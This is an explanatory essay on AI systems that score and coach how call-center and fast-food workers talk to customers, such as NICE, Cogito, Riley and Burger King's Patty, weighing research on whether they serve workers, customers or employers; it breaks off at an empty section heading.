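# AI Systems That Shape Human Behavior to Meet a Metric

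## How AI scores and coaches conversations at work

AI conversation coaching uses software to analyze and rate how workers talk to customers, and to get workers to change how they talk. Call centers adopted it first, and fast-food chains have since begun to try it at counters and drive-throughs. The software, called an AI coach, gives a worker, a call or a whole site a numerical score labeled as empathy, friendliness, sentiment or something similar. An employer can then set a target score and ask, pay or pressure workers to reach it.

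Using AI to score and coach conversations at work is a branch of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline work that human supervisors used to direct. Much of that software tracks what a worker does with a machine or a vehicle. A graphic in Scientific American lists the usual methods, including keystroke logging, email tracking, keycards, GPS and video. Conversation coaching targets how one person speaks to another, which is much harder to count than keystrokes. Researchers usually ask whether an AI system acts as people want, but these systems are used to get people to act as someone wants, and it is surprisingly hard to determine who that someone is.

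### One call, start to finish

*Real-Time Interaction Guidance*, NICE's manual for administrators of a product it sells to call centers, uses an invented company called Classics, Inc. as its running example. In a hypothetical call based on settings from the manual, a customer phones Classics to close an account.

Before calls begin, an administrator builds a profile for each team, choosing which behaviors the software will measure, which phrases it will search for, and what message the worker will see on screen in each case. For the customer service team at Classics, she picks four behaviors: empathy, speech velocity, building rapport and promoting self-service (pointing callers to the website or the app). She requires workers to say two phrases in the first thirty seconds, a welcome and a notice that the company may monitor the call. She also adds "cancel my account" to the list of customer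 phrases that trigger an alert.

Once the call connects, the software takes in the audio and uses speech recognition to turn it into a running transcript. The transcript records the words but loses the voice's pitch, loudness and speed, as well as the silences, all of which remain in the audio.

Scoring models work poorly with raw sound or text, so the software first converts both into measured quantities called features. Pace is the number of words spoken per minute. A pause is the gap between the end of one person's speech and the start of the other's. An interruption is a stretch in which both people talk at once. Pitch is the frequency of the voice, and its rise and fall over a sentence helps distinguish lively delivery from flat delivery. Set phrases are the easiest to detect because the software only has to search the transcript for them. Cogito's *Real-Time Coaching and Guidance for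 Your Agents*, an undated product page, describes software that focuses on the sound of the voice, using more than 200 acoustic signals and making a recommendation within a few hundred milliseconds.

Next, a model turns the features into a score. NICE trains its models on what it describes as billions of real consumer interactions. The manual gives no formula, but it does define each behavior. Being empathetic means acknowledging the issues the caller states and how they affect the caller. Active listening means responding in the conversation, and building rapport means acknowledging the request. Both also require the worker not to ask the caller to repeat anything. Where an employer measures both, a worker on a bad line who sensibly asks twice for an account number could score lower on both. All of these definitions concern what a worker says or refrains from saying, not what the worker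 feels.

The model takes a list of features from a call and returns a score, and an alert appears when the score drops below a threshold. The vendor builds the model and the employer sets the threshold. The worker can change only the features, and only some of them. Almost anyone can slow down, but nobody can do much during a call about an accent, a crackling line or a customer who was already furious.

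At Classics, a reminder appears on the worker's screen if thirty seconds pass without the notice about monitoring. If the caller says "cancel my account," the worker gets a message with advice for that situation. A gauge for each behavior shows one of three ratings (successful, neutral, needs improvement), and the administrator sets the boundaries between them. If the worker hurries and the empathy gauge drops, another alert appears. Classics has also just launched a rewards program, so its administrator has written an alert that reminds workers to thank customers for their business and to ask whether they would like to sign up. The alert is for a behavior called Acknowledge Loyalty, a name that describes the thanks but not the sales pitch.

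The worker cannot reply to any of this because the panel takes no input. In one version of the program, the worker can hide the panel, but the monitoring continues.

Supervisors can watch calls live. A smiley face beside the caller's number sums up the call. They can also see the overall score, current alerts and separate gauges, so they can step in before the worker hangs up. NICE describes the overall score as an indication of both the worker's performance and the caller's satisfaction. But a worker who deals kindly and competently with someone whose parcel went missing a month ago may still end up with an unhappy caller, and it isn't obvious how a single score should reflect both.

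The employer decides how to use the score after the call, and the manual does not tie it to pay. But GZERO Media's *Watching workers* describes Riley, an AI system that evaluates workers and suggests bonuses in about 100 US stores, including Dairy Queen, Taco Bell and Wendy's outlets. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the news outlet Capital & Main, which reported that some fast-food systems produce individual scores and rankings that can influence scheduling, discipline and job security.

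The most detailed case in *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move* (Waite, 2026) concerns driving rather than conversation. Waite interviewed Corrin Kearney, who delivers pizzas for a Domino's in North Texas. An app from the company Drivosity scores each of Kearney's trips from 0 to 100 on acceleration, braking, cornering and speed, and a leaderboard in the store shows the scores to the whole crew. Kearney says managers write up drivers who score below 85 and eventually lock them out of the system, which amounts to losing the job. This is one worker's account of one store, and neither Domino's nor Drivosity answered Waite's request for comment. But it illustrates the last stage of the process, when a score that could have been used for coaching becomes a condition of employment. A friendliness score could be used the same way wherever the law and the employer allow it.

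### Who gets the number, and when

Coaching systems differ in who receives the result and when. Some prompt the worker during the call, and some give feedback afterward, usually with a trainer involved. Others send scores only to managers.

NICE and Cogito both specialize in live prompts. Cogito lets an employer choose whether cues appear in a small companion app, as an alert that slides onto the screen, or inside the program the worker already has open. The employer can also vary how often cues appear by type of conversation or by how long the worker has been in the job, so a new hire might get more of them than a veteran. A live prompt comes while the worker can still improve the call, but the worker has only a few seconds to read it, judge it and act on it while a customer waits. A worker who thinks the advice is wrong can ignore it, but on a system like NICE's, the gauge may stay low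 and the supervisor can see it.

Feedback after a call is slower than feedback during it, but it leaves time to think. A trainer and a worker can play back a recording together, and the worker can explain that the caller was hard of hearing, which may be why the worker was shouting. Cogito's software also provides feedback after calls. It combines the nudges a worker has received across many calls into a personal coaching plan, and the worker can check progress against the plan's goals. Errors in the nudges carry over into the plan. If the software mistakes a quick regional accent for impatience, it will probably do so repeatedly, and the plan will try to correct a habit the worker doesn't have.

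Riley is a tool for managers. Chang (2024), in *Tech@Work*, reported that KFC, Taco Bell and Dairy Queen had begun to use it, and that it collects audio and video. It tracks how often employees offer a larger size or mention the loyalty program, and turns the results into individual performance scores. With this design, workers learn their scores only when a manager brings them up, through praise, a bonus or a reprimand. Any coaching comes from the manager, who uses the software's data as evidence.

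In practice, products combine these designs. Cogito's live cues come with a dashboard that alerts supervisors to calls that need attention and lets them listen in. The dashboard shows one score for the customer's experience and another for the employee's, which Cogito presents as a check on well-being over the shift. The software therefore both advises workers and estimates their state. On the same sales page, Cogito promises shorter calls, more problems solved at the first attempt and less stress for employees. The page is decent evidence that the features exist, but not that they help anyone.

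A live prompt shows the worker what the software has flagged, so they can connect it to the sentence they just spoke. When only the manager sees the score, weeks may pass before the conversation has consequences for the worker, who by then may not remember the customer.

### Burger King's Patty

Restaurant Brands International, which owns Burger King, announced in late February 2026 that it was testing Patty, an AI voice assistant in employees' headsets, in 500 US restaurants (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, Associated Press). Patty mostly helps run the restaurant. Employees can ask it how to make a menu item or tell it to take one off the digital menu. It alerts the manager when the drink machine is low on Diet Coke or a customer complains about a messy bathroom. But it can also track when employees say "welcome," "please" and "thank you," and share that with managers.

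Burger King's chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, says in Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* that the company worked with franchisees and customers to define friendliness in measurable terms, and picked out the phrases they most associated with good service. His account does not mention workers. The system runs on an OpenAI base model with Burger King's own software on top.

Reports and company statements differ on what happens to the words Patty picks up. According to Entrepreneur, the system transcribes each drive-through conversation and gives it a politeness score, which managers can view alongside speed of service and order accuracy. Sherry also mentions "friendliness scores" in *Burger King's New AI Assistant Is Designed to Be Helpful*. HCAMag's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot* reports that managers ask the assistant how their restaurant is scoring,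 and quotes Roux as saying the company is "iterating" on ways to capture tone as well as words.

"It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts," Burger King told the Associated Press. The company described Patty as a coaching tool and called the key words "one of many signals to help managers understand service patterns." *Burger King Uses AI to Score "Friendliness" at the Drive-Thru* (Fisher, 2026) reports that the company also says it does not intend the technology to record conversations or assess individual employees, and that it aggregates the results by team.

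These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A restaurant's friendliness figure is built from single orders, each taken by a particular person. If the system keeps a score for each interaction, as Entrepreneur reports, a manager with timestamps and a shift roster can often work out whose score it is, whatever the company intends. If the software adds up the words first and managers only ever see the total, they mostly cannot, except perhaps on a quiet night with one person on the headset. Burger King's statements cover the system's purpose but not how detailed its data is. Workers most need to know the level of detail, because the purpose can change with the next manager or software version.

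Patty's courtesy data goes to managers, who then coach the workers. Patty also talks to workers through their headsets all day about recipes and stock, but neither Burger King nor the reporters describe it telling someone mid-order to say "please." In that respect, Patty is closer to Riley than to NICE's panel.

A Burger King spokesperson told Entrepreneur that all US restaurants would have BK Assistant, the wider web and app platform, by the end of 2026. The spokesperson gave no such date for the headsets with Patty, which were being piloted in 500 of roughly 6,600 restaurants in February. On November 28, 2026, *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) described Patty as in use at Burger King but gave no new count of restaurants. In early December, the February figure is still the one to use for the headsets, and the platform's deadline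 is a few weeks away.

### Acting, proxies and targets

Workers who have to be pleasant to strangers all day are doing what the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called emotional labor in *The Managed Heart* (1983), which means managing one's feelings and their outward display because the job requires it. Hochschild distinguished two ways of doing this. In surface acting, workers display a feeling they don't have, as when someone puts on a warm voice for a caller they can't stand. In deep acting, workers try to feel what they display. The same worker might picture the caller as a frightened parent and soften toward them.

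On the telephone, a worker who cares about a customer and one who is pretending to can sound exactly alike. An AI coach has only the words and the sound to go on, so it scores how caring the worker seems, and either worker can score well. An employer who wants staff to care about customers could buy the same product and choose the same settings as one who wants them to seem to care.

Friendliness, like many goals, is hard to measure, so Burger King counts phrases as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. If a friendliness score were simply the share of three set phrases that a worker used, someone who said "welcome," "please" and "thank you" in a monotone while reading the next order would get three out of three, while a worker who recognized a regular, asked how her knee was healing and wished her luck with the surgeon would get zero. Burger King's real measure is presumably less crude, since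 the company describes the phrases as one signal among many, and Roux's interest in tone seems to be an attempt to narrow the gap between the score and actual friendliness. But tone is also a proxy, since a tired person with a flat voice can be very kind.

A rough proxy can be useful as long as no one is under pressure to raise it. Before anyone counts, friendly workers probably do say "thank you" more often than surly ones, so the count gives some indication of who is friendly. Once managers reward a high count, the surly workers start saying it too, and the count becomes less informative. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in the 1970s. Raising a score without improving what it should measure is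 called gaming. Fisher describes this danger at the drive-through: "friendliness becomes a metric to satisfy rather than a behavior to embody."

A proxy can also fail when nobody is gaming it. Kearney, the Domino's driver, told Waite that the app can take points off for braking suddenly to avoid a collision or accelerating hard to merge onto a highway. Smooth driving is a fair proxy for safe driving on most trips, but when safety matters most, the safer action can lower the score. A driver with a target to meet then has a reason to avoid that action.

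Failure isn't certain, because Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some targets work tolerably well for years. For example, a worker who starts saying "thank you" only because a manager is counting may find that customers are nicer in return, and may come to mean it.

### Whose goals?

In the theory of delegation, a principal is the party an agent is supposed to act for, as a lawyer acts for a client. Alignment is the degree to which an agent, human or artificial, acts on the principal's goals. AI researchers mostly apply the term to machines, but it fits employees just as well, and a coached conversation involves both kinds of agent. The worker acts for the employer and, in the ordinary sense of service, for the customer. The software advises the worker, but the worker did not buy it.

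Four parties have a stake in the call. The employer pays for the system, chooses the behaviors and sets the thresholds. The AI system's vendor builds the model and has its own reasons for wanting employers to measure more. NICE, for example, requires an additional license for each set of behaviors. The worker talks to the customer and supplies data. The customer supplies data too, since the software estimates the caller's mood or readiness to buy, but the customer cannot see the gauges and may have no sign that they exist other than a recorded notice or a scripted sentence.

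The interests of the company, its workers and its customers often coincide. Everyone gains when a worker explains a refund clearly and the customer does not have to call back. But their interests can also conflict. In NICE's settings, for example, a profile can guide workers toward customer satisfaction or likelihood to buy, but not both at once. Workers get credit for setting expectations and not interrupting under the satisfaction option, and for asking for the sale and overcoming objections under the sales option. Both options include empathy. An administrator must choose one for each profile, and neither the worker nor the caller has a say.

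The customer who rang Classics to close an account wants it closed, preferably in two minutes. The employer would rather keep the account. The worker wants the call to go decently and the gauges to stay out of the bottom band, and the vendor wants figures that will persuade Classics to renew. The prompt on the screen cannot serve all four equally.

The system could serve the goals of several groups. It may serve workers and customers, because good coaching makes a hard job easier to do well and customers get better treatment. It may serve the employer, who buys the system, decides what counts as a good conversation, and can reward or punish workers. Everyone, including the employer, may also end up working to raise the score as it gradually replaces what each of them wanted from the call. Or the worker may become part of what the AI optimizes, a human voice that the software adjusts to produce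 a result in the customer.

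## The case that coaching serves workers and customers

People who favor AI coaching see talking to customers as a skill. Some workers can calm an angry caller and find the problem in a few minutes. Others take much longer, but many of them could learn to work faster if someone told them promptly and in detail what was going wrong. In most call centers, that feedback comes from a supervisor who has little time and little information to work from.

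*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) describes how managers coached workers at a large American software company before it adopted AI. Managers met each worker once a week, went over a few conversations, and often only pointed to a weak number. The paper gives the example "You need to reduce your handling time." A worker who hears that knows the number is bad but not what to say differently to the next customer. It would help her more to hear that she should ask more questions at the start, so that she doesn't spend twenty minutes fixing the wrong problem.

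Supervisors also judge from very small samples. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied a European financial company where trainers used to pick three calls per worker before a coaching session. Each worker handled about 200 calls a month and saw their trainer every other week on average, so trainers reviewed at most about three calls in every hundred.

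Suppose two workers each handle one call in ten badly. If a trainer picks three of a worker's calls at random, there is a 73 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that all three are fine. One worker may well get a clean report while the other hears that a third of her calls went wrong, though they are equally good. A review of all 200 calls on file would usually give each a failure rate between 6 and 14 percent. The company's trainers also didn't always choose at random. Some went by call length, and they skipped recordings they thought unsuitable. Both trainers and workers told the researchers that the chosen calls were unrepresentative, and they sometimes argued about them.

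Software can process every call and apply the same definitions to each, whether or not the trainer likes the person who took it. CX Today's *AI Coaching Tools and QA in the Copilot Era*, an undated trade article, makes this case for the industry. It lists repeated explanations that hint at a broken process among the things that reviewers with a handful of recordings rarely catch. Catching them could help a worker, because if forty people a week ask her to explain the same letter, the letter is probably at fault, and a full record would show it.

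Scoring every call prevents a worker from being judged on an unlucky sample, but it doesn't correct mistakes the software repeats each time, such as classifying an accent as impatience. The fairness argument is therefore strongest where someone who knows the job reviews the results before the worker sees them. The company that Fouarge and colleagues studied had such a person on every team.

### A trainer with the whole record

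The company's customers call about matters such as pensions, deaths in the family and divorce. Fouarge and colleagues had data from 2023 on 147 workers in five teams, who took 187,839 calls. The AI was a classifier and did not generate text. It labeled call transcripts using categories the company had defined in advance: the topic; the time spent talking, in silence and on hold; and speech habits the company considered effective or ineffective.

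Trainers saw the results on a dashboard and decided what to pass on. Workers had no direct access to the dashboard, although trainers sometimes showed them charts of their progress. Workers got no on-screen prompts during calls. Coaching sessions still lasted thirty to sixty minutes with the same trainer, and only the trainer's information changed.

Trainers on two teams began using the data in May 2023, and trainers on two more began in July. The fifth team started in November, after the study period. The software had analyzed everyone's calls since before May, so the researchers could compare how the teams with the new coaching changed with how workers who didn't have it yet or never got it changed over the same months. The phone system assigned calls at random, so easier customers are unlikely to explain any difference.

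Handling time, which covers talking, silence and hold, fell by about 60 seconds, or between 9 and 10 percent, from an average of 636 seconds. Workers in their first four months saved 131 seconds (17 percent), while longer-serving workers saved 41 seconds (7 percent). About half of the overall saving came from less talking and more than a third from less time on hold, when the worker is usually asking a colleague or searching for information. Most of the reduction came from the longest handling times, and workers who were already quick hardly changed.

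If trainers were using the record to find gaps in people's knowledge, the gains should be largest on the subjects each person found hard. This was true for newcomers, whose calls became 149 seconds shorter on the two topics that had given each of them the most trouble. On all other topics the estimated saving was 63 seconds, which the researchers could not reliably distinguish from zero. Calls about unemployment show why a full record helps. They took fifteen minutes on average, longer than any other kind, but made up only 1 percent of the total. A trainer who chose three calls at random for each fortnightly session would come across one about once in thirty-four sessions, or less than once a year.

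Longer-serving workers improved in a different way. The share of their calls containing filler words ("um," "just") fell by about four percentage points, as did the share containing hedges ("maybe," "I think"). The estimated drops for newcomers were about as large but much less certain, because there were fewer newcomers.

The benefit to customers is less clear. Satisfaction rose by 0.44 points from an average of 8.2, but the result was only marginally significant. If the coaching had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap that large 5 to 10 percent of the time. Customers also rated only about 7 percent of calls. The evidence of improvement was stronger for newcomers, where satisfaction rose by 0.46 points. For longer-serving workers, who had tidied up their speech, the estimate was slightly negative and not significant.

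In the paper's appendix, workers who used more filler words, such as "um", tended to get higher satisfaction ratings, while hedging was unrelated to ratings. These simple correlations explain almost none of the variation in ratings, so they don't show that customers like filler words. But they don't support the company's decision to count filler words as a fault either. Hedging with "I think" is also sometimes the honest way to answer a question about a customer's pension.

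The design's main weakness is that it covered only five teams, each with its own trainer. If a couple of those trainers got better that summer for an unrelated reason, their teams' gains would look like an effect of the AI. The similar drops in the May and July groups are evidence against this. Many workers in the comparison group were also veterans who had outgrown the standard training, but leaving them out barely changed the estimate, to 65 seconds. A saving of around a minute seems a reasonable estimate.

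### Why the trainer may matter

Older experiments suggest that the trainer contributed a good deal. *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) compared an AI coach with human managers in training salespeople. Middle-ranked salespeople gained the most from the AI. The weakest got more feedback than they could absorb, and improved when the researchers reduced it. The strongest disliked taking feedback from a machine. Combining the AI's analysis with a human manager worked better than using either alone.

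The European company used much the same combination in everyday work, and its newest workers gained the most. That fits the idea that a trainer can hold back most of the software's findings and discuss only the one a beginner can act on this week. Fouarge and colleagues similarly argue that people who never use the tool themselves are less likely to suffer from information overload or follow its output blindly.

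*Hybrid human-AI coaching* (Eijkenboom, Fregin and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the productivity research, draws on interviews with trainers and workers one month and five months after the tool arrived. At first people resisted the tool and worried about surveillance. Later they came to trust its feedback, which they found more objective and consistent than a trainer's impressions. The study attributes the change to the company's openness about how it used the data and to the trainers' continued involvement. CX Today, whose readers buy these systems, also acknowledges the worry about surveillance, writing that when software scores everything, "agents stop feeling sampled and start feeling measured."

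Conditions at this employer were also favorable. Its staff had vocational qualifications or degrees, sector-wide agreements covered their jobs, and they had regular private sessions with a former colleague whose job was to help them improve. A fast-food worker whose manager receives a friendliness score has none of these advantages, so it would be rash to expect the same results in fast food.

### Passing on what good workers do

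Most of the other evidence comes from tools that suggest what to write in a text chat. Unlike coaching that scores people, these tools don't show workers a score. But they are relevant to the claim about skill, because a tool that has learned from a company's best workers might pass on some of what those workers know.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with data on 5,172 customer support workers, mostly in the Philippines, who helped small American businesses with payroll and accounting software. The developer trained the tool on past chats, labeled by how they turned out and whether a top performer had handled them. It then trained the tool further to favor empathetic replies. Workers could ignore the suggestions and followed about 38 percent of them. The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could again compare people who had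 it with people who didn't yet.

Workers with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. Workers who had the tool and two months' experience did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience.

Occasional software failures let the researchers test whether workers were learning from the tool or only copying its suggestions. During these failures, workers who had used the tool for several months still finished chats faster than they had before it arrived, and the effect grew with time. It appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Failures were rare and the estimates are rough, but this is the best evidence in these studies that workers gained skills they could use without the tool.

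Customers also became nicer. The researchers used a language model to rate the mood of customers' messages on a scale from −1 to 1, and it rose by 0.18, about half of the usual spread between workers. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. But the results of the company's follow-up survey, which asked customers whether they would recommend the worker, didn't change. Perhaps customers were less irritated during the chat but judged it afterward by whether their payroll worked. The change in tone still benefits workers, who read these messages all day, some of them abusive and in capital letters.

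*Human–AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether software can help people sound more caring. In the experiment, 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online peer-support network, wrote replies to posts by people in distress. Volunteers who got AI feedback on their drafts wrote replies that scored about 20 percent higher for empathy. Among those who said they found it hard to give support, the gain was about 39 percent. A model scored the replies, but human judges also preferred the assisted replies more often than the unassisted ones. Volunteers also reported more confidence in their ability to help.

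Researchers have since looked for the same effect in paid work. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarizes a year-long randomized experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, with 138 customer service workers and more than 250,000 conversations. Workers who got suggested replies answered 22 percent faster. Language models rated their messages as more empathetic, informative and helpful in offering solutions, with the largest gain in empathy.

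Customers' reactions depended on why they had written. People who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably more positive, because workers with the tool were better at finding out what was wrong and offering an alternative. This complicates the example of the customer who phones to close an account, since some of these customers may be glad to hear of another option. Their better mood doesn't show whether those who still wanted to leave could do so quickly. People complaining about the same problem for a second or third time hardly cheered up, because a kinder apology did not fix their repeated delivery problems.

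### When the best workers get worse

If coaching works by spreading the best workers' habits, it has little to offer those workers. At the software company, top performers with AI suggestions resolved a slightly smaller share of problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI may have distracted them or led them to settle for an adequate draft when they could have written a better one. These workers still followed more suggestions over time.

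That tool's drafts came from a version of GPT from around 2020, far behind current models, but the problem turned up again in a larger and better-designed test with a newer model. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week randomized trial in early 2024 at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, with 5,940 customer service workers who had been in the job for less than a year. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a possible solution. Access to the assistant raised average ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of workers with the lowest earlier ratings and fell by 0.28 for the fifth with the highest. Customers of that top group were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem.

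Luck can explain part of such a pattern, because people who have had an unusually good month tend to have a more ordinary one next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this in their data and found no strong sign of it. At Alibaba, there is also some direct evidence that the assistant disrupted top performers' work. Workers there handle several chats at once, and when top performers used the assistant, they spent more time away in other chats and took longer to reply. They used and trusted it less than other workers did, so blind reliance doesn't seem to explain the decline.

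The case for coaching still holds, but these findings count against giving everyone the same coaching. A company could let its best workers turn the prompts off and, on these figures, would lose very little. The European trainers could routinely make this kind of adjustment by spending the session on something else.

### Speed, and whose time it saves

A skeptic can fairly object that the firmest results concern speed, which is what employers want. Average handling time was the European company's most important measure of performance, and the company told its trainers to get it below 600 seconds both before and after the AI arrived. Shorter calls show that the coaching worked for the company, but they don't show that it helped workers or customers.

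Defenders have a decent answer to part of this, which is that callers don't like being on hold, and among newcomers hold time fell by 19 percent, more than any other part of the call. Someone calling about a parent's death would presumably rather talk to a worker who knows the rules than wait on hold while the worker looks for help. Ratings didn't fall overall, though they might have if workers had simply started to rush people. At Alibaba, customers served by workers who had the assistant wrote shorter messages and had to upload fewer pictures, so the customers had less to do too.

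The evidence that coaching helps solve customers' problems is weaker. At Alibaba, 38 percent of customers came back about the same issue within three days, and the assistant did not measurably change that rate on average. Ni and colleagues point out that the rules on what workers could offer had not changed, so a better conversation could still end in the same refusal. At the software company, the share of problems resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Fouarge and colleagues did not measure resolution, because the company they studied believed that virtually every question was eventually answered. They therefore can't tell whether some of the shorter calls led to a second call.

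Customers benefit mostly from quicker and more pleasant conversations, and the improvement is largest for those who reach a beginner. That is worth having, but it falls well short of the vendors' promise that workers will solve more problems at the first attempt.

### What workers got out of it

The studies offer less evidence on workers' own interests. Fouarge and colleagues report no results on pay, stress or turnover. Eijkenboom and colleagues found in interviews that people came to value the feedback, which is encouraging, but people could value the feedback without liking the job more.

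Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers in their first six months were about 10 percentage points less likely to leave if they had the tool, against a usual rate of 25 percent. That would be a large improvement in an industry where, by one estimate they cite, 60 percent of workers leave every year. They advise more caution about this result than about their others, because managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

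Zhang and Narayandas's *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* provides the most direct evidence on how workers felt. At an American meal delivery company that introduced AI suggestions during 2021, workers rated their mood at the end of each day on a seven-point scale from very unhappy to very happy. Workers who handled only chats, where the AI was available, rated their mood about two points higher once they had it, a change so large that it may be overstated. Workers who also handled phone calls or emails, where there was no AI, ended up about one point lower. Their mood improved on chat days but fell on the other days. The researchers think these workers had got used to the help and minded its absence.

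The tool made workers less likely to report a bad mood, but also less likely to report a very happy one. In interviews, they said they found it rewarding to solve a customer's problem themselves. Zhang and Narayandas suspect that choosing from suggested replies removes some of the work's strain and some of its satisfaction. That trade-off might suit a new worker who dreads the next chat better than someone who took the job because she is good with people.

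The largest gap in the evidence is pay, on which Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data. Managers told them that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical worker's take-home pay and usually depended on speed and the share of problems resolved. Workers who improved on both may well have earned more for a while, but the managers also said that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people reach them. A worker who has learned to finish a forty-minute chat in thirty-five minutes would then have to do so just to earn her old bonus.

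## The case that coaching serves the employer

When a company raises its targets because too many workers are reaching them, it keeps much of the gains from coaching. Many sociologists of work would expect this. A company that hires someone to answer phones buys eight hours of her time, then has to turn those hours into the conversations it wants. Coaching is one way to do that. The worker may learn something and the customer may be pleased, but the company decides what counts as a good conversation with its own business in mind.

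### Feeling for a wage

This argument is much older than AI coaching. For *The Managed Heart* (1983), Hochschild sat in on classes at Delta Airlines' training center around 1980, interviewed twenty Delta officials, and spent three to five hours each with thirty flight attendants from several airlines. She begins with private life, where party guests try to enjoy themselves because they owe it to the host, and mourners try to feel sad. She calls the standards behind these efforts feeling rules, because they tell people what feelings they owe each other. Friends can renegotiate the rules. Someone who always has to listen to a friend's troubles can complain or stop calling.

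An employee has much less room to negotiate. Trainers and supervisors direct her efforts, and the company sets the rules in its manuals. The exchange also becomes unequal, since a passenger may snap at a flight attendant but she may not snap back. Her effort to feel or hide an emotion is now part of what she sells for a wage.

Delta taught flight attendants to think of the cabin as their living room and the passengers as their guests. For angry passengers, one instructor recommended imagining that something terrible had happened to them. She had once learned that a man who cursed at her had just lost his son. This technique is deep acting taught as a job skill, and it is humane. But the class focused on how attendants could get rid of their own anger, and took the conditions that caused it, such as crew size, as given.

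Hochschild also interviewed five bill collectors. At the agency she studied, the boss wanted staff to get angrier, and collectors had to suppress any sympathy for debtors. One collector got a pat on the back for a complaint that would have counted against a flight attendant. Airlines needed customers to come back and the agency needed debtors to pay, so they required opposite emotions from their workers. This comparison is some of the book's best evidence that the feelings employers require depend on their purposes. An AI coach can also be tailored to the employer's purpose. NICE's sales setting, for example, gives workers credit for overcoming a customer's objections.

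Hochschild was most concerned about estrangement, in which workers lose touch with their own feelings. She thinks of emotions as signals about a person's situation. Anger, for example, may be a sign that someone is being treated badly. A person who overrides these signals all day may stop noticing them. One flight attendant said that after long trips she couldn't come down from the cheerfulness she had worked up for passengers. Others protected themselves by only pretending, and then worried that they were phony.

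Hochschild chose Delta partly because it demanded more of its staff than other airlines did, and she presents her book as a set of illustrated ideas, so it shows that estrangement can happen but not how often. Later research on exhaustion tests for harm more directly. She also thought that the benefits of managing feelings usually outweighed the harm, and that a flight attendant could be satisfied with how personal her service had been. Conditions worsened when airlines packed in more passengers. A union official at Pan American calculated that flights with twelve or fourteen attendants would have needed twenty to match the ratio of attendants to passengers ten years earlier. The airlines still asked for sincere smiles, and many attendants gave quick, thin ones.

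### The next voice in the headset

Call centers brought a similar conflict to telephone work. Woodcock's *Working the Phones* (2017) recounts that Rockwell International introduced the automatic call distributor in the mid-1970s. The device shared incoming calls evenly among a pool of workers, which made large call centers practical. Once companies connected telephones to computers, they could also record how long each call lasted and how long workers took between calls.

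Taylor and Bain's *'An assembly line in the head'* (1999) is the best-known description of what this does to call-centre workers. The assembly line is the worker's knowledge that as soon as she finishes one call, there will be another. Taylor and Bain also pointed to a conflict between the number of calls managers want and the quality they want in each. If a caller starts to cry, the worker can comfort him and lengthen her average call, or hurry him along and be less kind than the company asks.

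For a long time, employers could measure speed far more cheaply than kindness. A worker under pressure could meet her time target by being a little brusque, and a supervisor who heard only a few of her calls might never notice. Empathy scoring lets the employer press her for both speed and kindness. The conflict that Taylor and Bain described remains, and the worker still has to settle it on each call.

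In a 2017 Discover Society interview, *The Call Centre and the Future of Work*, Woodcock compares computerized monitoring with the methods of Frederick Taylor, the engineer who studied and timed manual work to stop workers from deliberately going slowly. Call-center computers automatically do much of what Taylor needed people with stopwatches to do. Hochschild saw a similar separation of planning from doing at Delta, where twenty-four "method analysts" maintained forty-three manuals for jobs dealing with the public. She drew on Harry Braverman, a critic of modern work, who argued that decisions move up the company and leave the people below with less skilled jobs.

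This argument is compatible with the evidence that coached newcomers learn faster, because people can get better at a job while making fewer of its decisions. A new worker who slows down when prompted may handle the call better than she would have alone. But the software determines when she should slow down by applying a standard that someone else chose, whereas an experienced worker would once have judged that for herself.

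Many call-center workers had little discretion for AI coaching to take away. Holman and colleagues, whose international survey Woodcock cites, rated jobs by how much freedom workers had and how intensively managers monitored them. They put 67 percent of workers in low- or very low-quality jobs and 12 percent in high- or very high-quality ones. The survey describes call centers before today's AI coaches arrived.

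### Six mechanisms of control

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use algorithms to control work. It starts from the economist Richard Edwards's earlier idea that employers have to direct, evaluate and discipline workers. It describes two mechanisms for each of these tasks, and all six have some counterpart in conversation coaching.

Software directs workers by recommending actions, such as sounding more empathetic, and by restricting what they can do or see. For example, workers can't reply to NICE's panel.

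Employers evaluate workers by recording and rating what they do, which gives managers a score to compare across people. This makes empathy look like a quantity that one worker has more of than another. The score leaves out the circumstances each worker faced, unless someone adds them back. A worker who spends Monday on billing errors will probably find it harder to keep her callers happy than a colleague who spends it taking orders.

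Discipline works through rewards and replacement. Riley, the system that suggests bonuses for fast-food workers, is an example of the use of rewards. Replacement means using the data to remove people who fall short and bring in others. Corrin Kearney describes something close to replacement, in which managers locked low-scoring Domino's drivers out of the system.

The six mechanisms are a classification of what an employer can do with the software, not a measure of how many employers do it. At the European financial company, where trainers decided which findings to raise, control was much milder than it would be with a gauge tied to pay. But the company chose that arrangement, and a new manager could presumably change it.

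### What AI adds to the smile

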